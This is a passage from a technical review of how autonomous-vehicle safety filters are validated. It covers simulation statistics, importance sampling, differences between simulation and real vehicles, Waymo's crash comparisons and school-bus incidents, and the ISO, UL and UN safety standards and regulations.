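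Musau and colleagues found such a part in a safety layer for a model racing car at one-tenth scale. The layer predicts where the car could go over a short time. If the prediction touches an obstacle or another car's predicted path, a simple fallback controller takes over. The researchers tested three driving programs in a simulator, each in twelve settings with five one-minute runs per setting. Adding up their results gives these totals:

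| Driving program | Runs with a collision, no safety layer | Runs with a collision, safety layer on |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network using a camera | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Musau and colleagues had assumed but not verified that the fallback controller was safe, so the remaining collisions don't refute the reachability mathematics. The third program had ten collisions with the layer, all at the lowest speed with two cars on the track, where it had none without the layer. In later experiments, the researchers made the layer look much further ahead and the collisions stopped, but the fallback controller did far more of the driving.

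Simulations also find ordinary software bugs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulated town traffic. In a small roundabout, the car sometimes replanned its path around a merging vehicle, hit an internal error and stayed where it was. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, which a tester would probably not have thought to specify. The developers fixed the bug after Liu and colleagues reported it.

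### The rule of three

How low must the violation rate be if *n* runs produce no violation? Suppose that each run has the same unknown probability *p* of a violation and that the runs are independent. The probability that all *n* are clean is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

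For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if 10,000 runs produce no violations, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the violation rate is 0.03 percent per run. If each run lasts 40 seconds at 30 metres per second, it covers 1.2 kilometres, and all 10,000 cover 12,000 kilometres. At 95 percent confidence, the test therefore excludes only rates above three violations in 12,000 kilometres, or one in 4,000.

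The 95 percent means that a policy with a violation rate above the limit would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. The probability that this particular policy is below the limit also depends on how plausible each rate was beforehand, so it need not be 95 percent. If all values of *p* are assumed to be equally plausible beforehand, Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate of 1/(*n* + 2), here about one violation in 12,000 kilometres, but other assumptions give different estimates.

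For 99 percent confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. If the test produces one violation, the 95 percent limit rises to 4.7/*n*, and with two it rises to 6.3/*n*. A team that repairs its policy after a violation can't drop the bad run and keep the clean ones, because the clean runs came from the old policy. Jones's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that this kind of inference assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Retraining a neural network breaks that assumption, but the theorem about the mask still holds.

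The runs must also be independent. Ten thousand runs that replay the same 100 traffic situations with a deterministic policy count as only 100 runs, which raises the limit to 3 percent. The number of scenarios can be small even without repeats. The lane-changing experiment used 5.1 hours of recordings in 12.5-second pieces, which makes about 1,470 scenarios if they don't overlap, with about 290 in the fifth used for testing. Zero collisions in 290 scenarios is compatible with a collision rate of 1 percent, roughly the rate for agents trained and tested without a mask. The statistics alone hardly distinguish agents with the mask from those without it, so the case for the mask in that experiment rests on the proof.

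In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from fewer tests by assuming that a car which passes one test case will very probably pass similar ones. The range of similar cases is smaller for harder cases. Autoware passed all 36 of their cases in which another vehicle cuts in, and their method aims at 95 percent confidence that the car has mastered the skill. If the 36 cases were independent and random, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to about 8 percent. Their conclusion is stronger because, in the calculation for these cases, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero.

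### Comparison with human drivers

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this kind of reasoning to test drives on public roads. Human drivers in the United States at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same result. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

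Measuring a rate takes longer than bounding it. After *k* deaths, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 1.96/√*k* of the estimate, so a margin of 20 percent requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human fatality rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles are required, and that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

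The human death rate has barely changed. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. A test against that rate requires 273 million miles (439 million kilometres) without a death, about 37,000 times the distance in the 10,000 simulated runs. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a lower rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles.

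Even for ordinary crashes, a less demanding measure than deaths, 10,000 clean runs are too few to show that a system is as safe as human drivers. Liu and colleagues report 3 crashes per million miles for drivers in Michigan. The upper limit of one in 4,000 kilometres is about 130 times as high.

A simulator can cover more distance than a test fleet. About 1.3 million runs without a violation would bring the limit down to the Michigan crash rate, and 366 million would bring it down to the 2025 fatality rate. The second number isn't feasible with a slow filter. Wang and Althoff's filter needs 473 milliseconds per plan and makes 100 plans in each 40-second simulated run, so 366 million runs would take one server about 550 years.

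### Importance sampling

Most of that computing time would go into uneventful driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent in the simulation and then corrects the results for the increased frequency.

Suppose a driver cuts in sharply in one run out of 100,000, and the policy crashes in a tenth of those cases. The true crash rate is one in a million, so it takes about 30 million runs to see 30 crashes. If the simulated driver cuts in during half of all runs, the policy crashes in 5 percent of them, and 600 runs are enough to see 30 crashes. Each crash then gets a weight equal to the natural probability of a cut-in divided by its simulated probability, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 1/50,000. Multiplying 30 crashes by this weight and dividing by 600 runs again gives a crash rate of one in a million.

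In general, let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a traffic sequence *x* in normal traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered traffic. The estimate from *n* runs is

$$P(\text{crash}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{crash}\mid x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

A good *q* is hard to find. A drive contains thousands of decisions by many vehicles, and altering all of them makes the weights vary so much that the estimate becomes useless. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore left nearly all the traffic natural and used a neural network to set the probability that the most critical nearby vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre at a given moment. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, discarding all the moments without danger, which were more than 99 percent of the steps.

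On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed in one in 6.3 million runs in normal traffic and one in about 310 in the altered traffic. Estimating the crash rate with a 30 percent margin of error took 190 million runs in normal traffic and an average of 91,000 in the altered traffic. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, where 156 and 117 tests were enough for the same margin.

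The altered traffic must still be able to produce every kind of crash that normal traffic can. If it practically never produces one kind, the estimated crash rate is too low, and the sample doesn't reveal the error. In one comparison, Feng and colleagues trained the network on data from its own current behaviour, and testing in the resulting traffic underestimated the crash rate. They could detect this because they had also made 234 million runs in normal traffic, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

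Other methods look for failures without estimating a crash rate. One is adaptive stress testing, which *How corner is a corner case?* (2026) lists alongside importance sampling. It searches for the most likely ways to make the car fail, which helps engineers find weaknesses.

### Why the estimate depends on the traffic model

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the result of a very long simulation in normal traffic, which is represented by a model fitted to recorded driving. If real drivers in the example above cut in five times as often as in the model, the true crash rate is one in 200,000, but the 600 runs still give one in a million, and more runs would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

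*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) warns that the simplified random models common in rare-event simulation can make it less realistic. Feng and colleagues modelled the road layout and the moving vehicles but left out other factors, such as the weather.

Liu and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Feng's, went further in their 2026 study. Recordings of ordinary driving contain too few crashes to show how crashes happen, so they gave each simulated driver a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. They then adjusted the probabilities of different human errors until the mix of crash types matched the records. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's data. This agreement is partly a result of tuning the model to crash statistics, though Liu and colleagues regard it as confirmation of the model. The comparison also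 covers only human drivers interacting with each other, so it doesn't show whether the model captures how people react to an automated car that brakes earlier or more often than they expect.

An error in the traffic model matters more when the measured crash rate is close to the human rate. Around 3,500 simulated laps gave Autoware an estimated 3,010 crashes per million miles, about a thousand times the human rate. A fivefold error in the traffic model would still leave Autoware far worse than human drivers, but for a car close to the human rate, it would determine whether the car appeared better or worse than they are.

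With a masked policy, the estimated crash rate can depend almost completely on the traffic model. If the mask is correct and the simulated drivers stay within its assumptions, the rate is zero however the simulator weights its runs. All the crashes come from drivers who break the assumptions, so the estimate depends on how often they do. Yan and colleagues' masked agent crashed in 13.4 percent of three-lane episodes in which a neighbouring vehicle could force its way in. At that rate, there would be a crash about every 75,000 kilometres if the situation arises once in 10,000 kilometres, but only about every 750,000 if it arises once in 100,000. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) proposes guiding the simulation with records of real crashes, which contain such behaviour.

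### A braking filter that failed on a real truck

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) provides the clearest measured case of a filter that behaved differently on hardware. The filter computes the highest acceleration its barrier function permits and applies the lower of that and the controller's choice. The paper used a hand-written cruise controller, but the same method could filter a neural network's output.

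A heavy truck without a trailer follows another vehicle at 16 metres per second, 27.4 metres behind it. The required distance at that speed is 21.5 metres. The vehicle in front then brakes hard to a standstill. In simulation, the truck with the filter keeps at least the required distance throughout. On the real truck, the same filter "consistently fails to meet the safety requirements". The lead vehicle's behaviour can't explain the difference, because the researchers fed the real truck a recording of the same braking manoeuvre they had used in simulation.

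In the model, the truck carried out every acceleration command immediately. The real truck's engine and brakes responded late, and its actual acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 metres per second squared. When the researchers added the measured difference to the simulator, the simulated truck failed too.

They then gave the filter an extra margin for differences of up to 4.5. With the best-documented setting, the truck kept its distance in all three runs, but it followed almost 5 metres further back than before. The new theorem is weaker. It guarantees only that the truck will not come more than 4.4 metres closer than the required distance, and it relies on the limit of 4.5, which the researchers estimated from their own recordings. In four of the nine settings they tried, the truck came too close, by up to 1.3 metres.

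In *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control*, Molnar, Alan and colleagues (2022) simulate a truck controller that is provably safe without delay and show that it fails to keep a safe distance when they add a half-second delay. They fix this by predicting the truck's state half a second ahead and basing the command on that prediction. This works exactly only if the vehicle in front transmits what it is about to do; otherwise, the controller also needs a margin for prediction errors.

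### Other differences between simulator and road

Simulated and real vehicles differ in more than delay. According to *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment* (2025), tyres, road surface, wind and load make it infeasible to model a real vehicle accurately. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compared test-track drives with simulations of the same drives and found that the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modelled a slight climb inaccurately.

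A count of violations can hide differences between simulated and real driving. In *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026), a small vehicle with a policy trained in simulation avoided a cardboard box in every real trial, so its violation count was zero. But its path varied more from side to side than in the simulator, which reduced its safety margin.

Perception changes how often a filter has to act. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) reports tests of a filter that keeps a robot away from electrical equipment. The filter halted the robot only on the real hardware. The simulated robot had exact positions, whereas the real one had to estimate them and its measurements lagged behind its movements, which probably brought it closer to the limits. Liu and colleagues likewise gave Autoware the true positions of all vehicles, so their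 crash rate leaves out crashes that might have happened because the cameras and laser scanners missed something. They name simulated sensor data and the realism of simulated drivers as the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

Simulators can also overcount violations. *VLPSA* (2026) tests a safety filter for a robot arm in a simulator whose simplified collision shapes extend beyond the visible objects. Real penetration occurred in 41 percent of the collisions recorded with the filter, compared with 89 percent of those recorded without it. The raw collision count therefore understates the filter's effectiveness.

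Simulation may not even show which of two masks is better, because such errors can affect some designs more than others. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a "performance flip", in which the ranking on the track differs from the one in simulation. A mask that needs long computations could well rank lower on the road than in simulation, because its delay matters only on the road.

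## What driving on real roads shows

University researchers have tested verified filters on a few hours of real or recorded driving, and their papers describe each filter in full. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes crash counts for hundreds of millions of miles, but these reflect the whole driving system rather than any single filter in it.

### A fail-safe plan in recorded Munich traffic

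*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to bring formal checks to city traffic. Its software checks the plans of any motion planner, learned or hand-written, and guarantees legal safety. Like Wang and Althoff's motorway filter, it predicts every legal movement of other road users and always keeps a verified trajectory to fall back on. Pek's doctoral thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), explains that the software finds the last point on the planner's proposed trajectory from which the car can still reach safety, then computes a fail-safe trajectory from there. If it finishes in time, it stores the proposed trajectory up to that point along with the fail-safe one, and the car drives the proposed part.

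Suppose the stored plan is to keep driving for one second and then brake. If the layer verifies the next stretch of road within that second, the car postpones the braking. If the computation runs late, the car brakes as planned, so a slow computer makes the ride less comfortable but doesn't break the guarantee.

The 2020 evaluation simulated the car's driving in traffic recorded on real roads. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, an account by the researchers' university, the team built a virtual test environment from data recorded on test drives in Munich. In these simulations, the software prevented accidents and brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies. The urban scenarios in Pek's thesis include a left turn at an intersection, lane changes in dense traffic and jaywalking pedestrians. The car executed only verified trajectories, even with a planner that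 ignored other road users. As in the lane-changing experiment, though, the recorded drivers couldn't react to the car. Benjamin Heydecker, a transport researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, limited the result to "certain specified road and traffic environments".

Pek also put the layer around a reinforcement learning agent that changed lanes, again only in simulation. The agent never caused a collision with the layer on, but crashed in nine of ten runs with it off, 30 seconds to seven minutes into the run. That is a harsh baseline, as it was for the lane-changing agents whose mask was removed.

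### Tests in a real car

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) tried an earlier version of the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. The Munich group later installed its layer in a BMW 7 Series and ran 127 driving experiments.

In one of them, the researchers placed a foam car in the lane and gave the BMW a deliberately bad planner, which chose random speeds and swung from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 metres per second without reacting to the foam car. The layer then took over and stopped the BMW just in front of it. In another, a car that existed only in the BMW's software cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian whose movements were simulated.

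The car stayed safe in all 127 experiments. The experiments show that a real vehicle can follow the fail-safe trajectories and that the software is fast enough, taking under 40 milliseconds per check. But the planner's maximum speed was 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), and the traffic was much simpler than in a city.

The group recorded a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and checked the driver's choices afterwards to find out how often the layer would intervene in dense traffic. On the drive with the most interventions, the layer failed to verify 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.6 percent. The researchers reviewed all 101 by hand.

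| Reason for the intervention | Cases | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Solver failed although a solution existed | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

More than half of the interventions were unnecessary. Most of these happened because the prediction did not include right of way. Adding that rule would let the car drive more freely, but the theorem would then also have to assume that oncoming drivers give way.

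A later German project combined a planner with logic-based safety functions in a prototype car and tested it in urban scenarios. The system predicted the most likely paths of other road users rather than all their legal movements, which is a weaker basis for a guarantee. Krasowski tested two safe reinforcement learning methods on hardware to confirm that they run in real time, but notes that researchers still train and evaluate such agents mainly in simulation. None of these tests involved a masked reinforcement learning policy driving in public traffic.

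### The latest fleet comparison

On its *Safety Impact* page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

The page's text gives no interval values for these totals. The last column of the table comes from *Do time of day and day of week matter*, an earlier analysis by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues on Waymo's website that covers 127 million miles up to September 2025.

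| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction to June 2026 | Reduction to September 2025 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% (77 to 88) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 86% (80 to 93) |
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 90% (78 to 100) |

The newest percentages imply three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 58 at the human rate. If the human rate is exact, a count of three gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 85 to 99 percent for the reduction. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

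Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, while operators of automated vehicles must report even minor ones. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury rate upward, using an estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo doesn't correct the airbag and serious-injury rates in this way.

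Location affects crash rates even more. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo research quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. So Waymo weights the benchmark by how much it drives in each part of a city. Scanlon and colleagues also adjusted for the time of day, since crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver.

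An outside study found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American insurers' research institute, counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. The study also found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

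### The crashes that remain

Waymo's results differ widely between types of crash. The table shows crashes with any injury.

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing or turning at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 |
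| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this pattern after 56.7 million miles, with 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections (interval 87 to 99 percent).

Rear-end crashes have fallen least, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them the automated car is probably the one in front. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crash reports from all American operators. Among the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars ran into another vehicle only 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, since every such crash has one car in each role. Jang took the roles from the reports' data fields because a language model reading the operators'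 written accounts identified only 7 of 26 cases in which the automated car struck the other vehicle.

Legal safety leaves out these crashes, and a car that brakes whenever it can't verify another action could cause more of them. Jang found that automated cars were standing still in 52 percent of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65 percent for human-driven cars, which gives no sign that unexpected stops are a particular problem for automated cars. But this comparison can't detect crashes in which a car brakes abruptly and is still moving when the other vehicle hits it.

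Empty cars also affect the comparison, because they have no occupants to injure. In Jang's sample, 28 percent of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 percent of human crashes. Among driverless crashes with a passenger on board, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys have fallen by about as much as crashes that injure someone.

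### Why crash rates can't isolate a mask

The fleet record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets they serve, but it covers only that operational design domain. None of the cities gets much snow. The comparison also excludes motorways, where Waymo has driven few miles, so it provides no evidence about the lane change at 30 metres per second.

Waymo's results also don't carry over to other companies. Under the stricter of Jang's two definitions of driverless operation, Waymo accounts for 455 of the 456 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. Other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. The British Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026) cites the Waymo results for 56.7 million miles and warns that they are specific to one operator. Liu and colleagues found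 that Autoware, whose simulated crash rate was about a thousand times that of human drivers, had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested.

Waymo's crash rate combines the effects of sensors, maps, learned software, remote staff and the choice of streets, across many software releases. Suppose a fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with a mask that can overrule its planner. Its crash record would be the same whether the rate without the mask were 0.7, because the planner rarely proposes anything dangerous, or 7, because the mask constantly corrects a poor planner.

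To separate the two, a company would have to drive the same routes with and without the mask, as Krasowski, Wang and Althoff did in simulation, or publish a log of every intervention and work out what would have happened without each one. The Munich group's table of 101 cases is a small example of such a log.

Waymo's *Safety Impact* page explains that the company tests each release against acceptance criteria and makes a safety case before deployment. The page doesn't describe the system as a masked reinforcement learning policy, and it doesn't specify which parts of the planner are learned or whether a rule-based check can veto them. Mobileye has published its RSS rules, but the rules alone don't show how a particular car applies them or what can override them.

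### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Crash statistics also miss dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that, according to Texas officials, Waymo cars had illegally passed such buses at least 19 times between the start of the school year and December 2025. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that month to update their software.

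The violations continued, and the school district in Austin had counted about two dozen by January, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). None involved a collision, so they don't affect Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which shows 84 percent fewer injury crashes in Austin. Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars met, so we can't calculate a violation rate to test that claim.

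The best-documented case happened in Austin on January 12, 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

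The rule seems to have been in place, since the car stopped, and perception worked at least well enough to prompt the right question. The failure clearly on record is one of interpretation, because a person gave the wrong answer when asked whether the signals were active. The software then let the car proceed on that answer alone, although the evidence against it was still in view.

A mask with a perfect school-bus rule would have failed the same way, because it would have received the wrong state. A mask that only checks for collisions might not have stopped the car either, since passing a bus is illegal even when no child is in the way.

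Designers could instead treat the assistant's answer as one more uncertain observation. Suppose the car is 90 percent sure that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions wrongly one time in twenty. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

A shield that requires 95 percent certainty before it lets the car pass a bus would make the car wait when it is less certain. The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily at a parked bus whose signals are off, until another source confirmed that it could pass.

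One case doesn't explain the others. Claims Journal describes incidents in which the cars failed to slow or stop fully, which suggests an earlier fault, either in perception or in how the software represented the rule. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall, a software update, did not fully solve the problem. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that another Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Austin on March 25, and the NTSB added that case to its investigation. In its preliminary account, the agency had not determined a probable cause for any of the incidents. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

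## What driving standards and regulations require

A driverless car needs permission to use public roads long before it has driven enough miles for reliable crash statistics. The newest regulations therefore require the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Why regulators prefer a safety case to a fixed test

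The developers of the masked motorway car might claim that it will not run into stationary vehicles. They would argue that the mask always leaves room to stop, as long as the brakes, sensors and software do what the proof assumes. As evidence, they would present the proof, the results of brake tests and data on how often the cameras miss a stationary lorry. A reviewer looking for gaps might then notice that all the brake tests took place on dry roads.

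Passing a fixed set of tests is not enough to show that an automated driving system is safe, because the system meets far more situations than any test could list, and developers who know the list can train a policy to pass it. A fixed test is enough for a simple component such as a brake, which will very probably stop a car from 100 kilometres per hour an eleventh time if it has already done so ten times. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's law on fully automated vehicles, requires tests and also documents from the manufacturer, citing the complexity of these systems as the reason for the documents.

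The UN rules adopted in June 2026 depend even less on tests. In March 2026, Japan's representative told the other delegations that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to UN session reports reproduced in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, points out that a safety case has the political advantage of being usable by countries with very different approval systems.

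### Which documents are law

Technical standards published by ISO and UL are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The same is true of IEEE 2846, the standard on assumptions about other drivers.

UN vehicle rules become law through two treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and member countries recognise each other's approvals. The 1998 Agreement also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 Agreement and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 under the 1998 Agreement. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the adopted text of Regulation No. 185 is document WP.29/2026/137 with late amendments. Most of these are editorial, but some change the requirements for fallback manoeuvres and data recording.

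Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of member countries object. That date is the end of the six-month objection period set by a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026. The notice corrects, for this regulation, the UN News report that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote.

GTR No. 26 is a global technical regulation, which formally exists once the forum votes for it but doesn't bind any manufacturer until a country writes it into national law (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Member countries should start that process after the vote, and a country that decides against adopting the regulation must give its reasons in writing.

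| Document | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083, UL 4600 | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation No. 171 (driver assistance) | In force since September 2024 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (automated driving) | Adopted, but not in force before late January 2027 |
| GTR No. 26 (automated driving) | Established, but binding only through national law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, last amended in March 2026 |
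| Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, with the safety principles still in draft |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published, and mandatory for new types from July 2027 |
| US guidance on automated driving | Voluntary, with an update in preparation |

### Faults, and hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers hazards that arise when hardware or software malfunctions. Developers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation occurs and whether a driver could prevent the harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and higher levels require stricter development and testing.

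A memory error could change the mask's output for "change left" from 0 to 1 while another car is alongside. This hazard would probably get level D because injuries at motorway speed could be fatal, cars change lanes often, and nobody is at the wheel to intervene. For random hardware failures at that level, the standard suggests a target of less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A car travelling at 30 metres per second would cover about 11 billion kilometres in that time.

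This target makes masks attractive to engineers because nobody knows how to develop a large neural network to level D, while a small program that checks the network's proposed actions is a more realistic candidate. The strict requirements then apply mainly to the checker, as long as a fault in the network's computer can't also disable it. The car must also be able to stop safely if the checker fails.

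The target of one failure in 100 million hours covers only malfunctions. If the cameras work but the network mistakes a lorry for an overhead sign, nothing has failed as ISO 26262 defines failure. Such hazards fall under ISO 21448, published in 2022, which covers functions that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation, as well as foreseeable misuse. Most of the false premises discussed earlier also fall under this standard, such as when a wet road reduces braking or a driver brakes harder than the model assumes is possible.

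ISO 21448 classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers first deal with the known hazardous scenarios. If the stopping-distance mask is unsafe on wet roads, they can assume weaker brakes or exclude rain from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. They then search for unknown hazardous scenarios until they can argue that few remain. A proof covers all the scenarios in its model but no others, so it helps with the first task but not much with the second. The standard requires developers to choose their own limit for the remaining risk.

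EU law makes the same distinction. Its regulation defines "functional safety" as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions and "operational safety" as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without a fault, such as missed detections, fog or errors by other road users. A manufacturer seeking EU approval must therefore address both kinds of hazard, whether or not it uses the ISO standards.

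### Learned components and the whole vehicle

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to components that use artificial intelligence. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers the choice of training data, the errors a trained model makes on unfamiliar inputs, and the monitoring of the model in use.

The amount of work a masked policy requires depends on which learned parts the safety argument relies on. If a verified mask receives the correct state, errors in the policy network affect comfort and progress more than safety. The mask depends on the perception network's output, so that network needs safety evidence. A mask learned from examples, like the neuro-symbolic one described earlier, needs it too.

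Two further documents deal with the vehicle as a whole. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems that don't need constant supervision. UL 4600, first published in 2020 and in its third edition since 2023, is a standard for the safety case itself. It lists many topics, and the developer must cover each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It also requires an independent assessment, but it sets no minimum performance.

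A reviewer using such a list would have to consider problems that are not covered by the theorem that the mask keeps the car at a safe distance. These include what happens after a fail-safe stop in the middle lane, whether a mechanic could misalign a sensor, and how a remote assistant's wrong answer affects the car.

### What the UN rules require

Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 have much the same technical content. Sidley describes the January draft of the GTR, which requires five main things of a manufacturer:

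- a safety management system for the whole life of the vehicle, with regular independent audits
- tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, in test environments whose limitations the manufacturer understands
- a safety case for the conditions in which the system will drive
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road
- a recorder for safety-related data.

The safety management system covers decisions that a test of the finished car may not reveal. Suppose an engineer finds that the mask makes the car brake too often and raises the assumed braking from 6 to 7 metres per second squared. The stopping distance the software calculates from 30 metres per second falls from 75 to 64 metres, although the real brakes are no stronger. A good management system would require somebody to compare the new value with brake tests before the update reaches the fleet, and an auditor would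 check that this happens.

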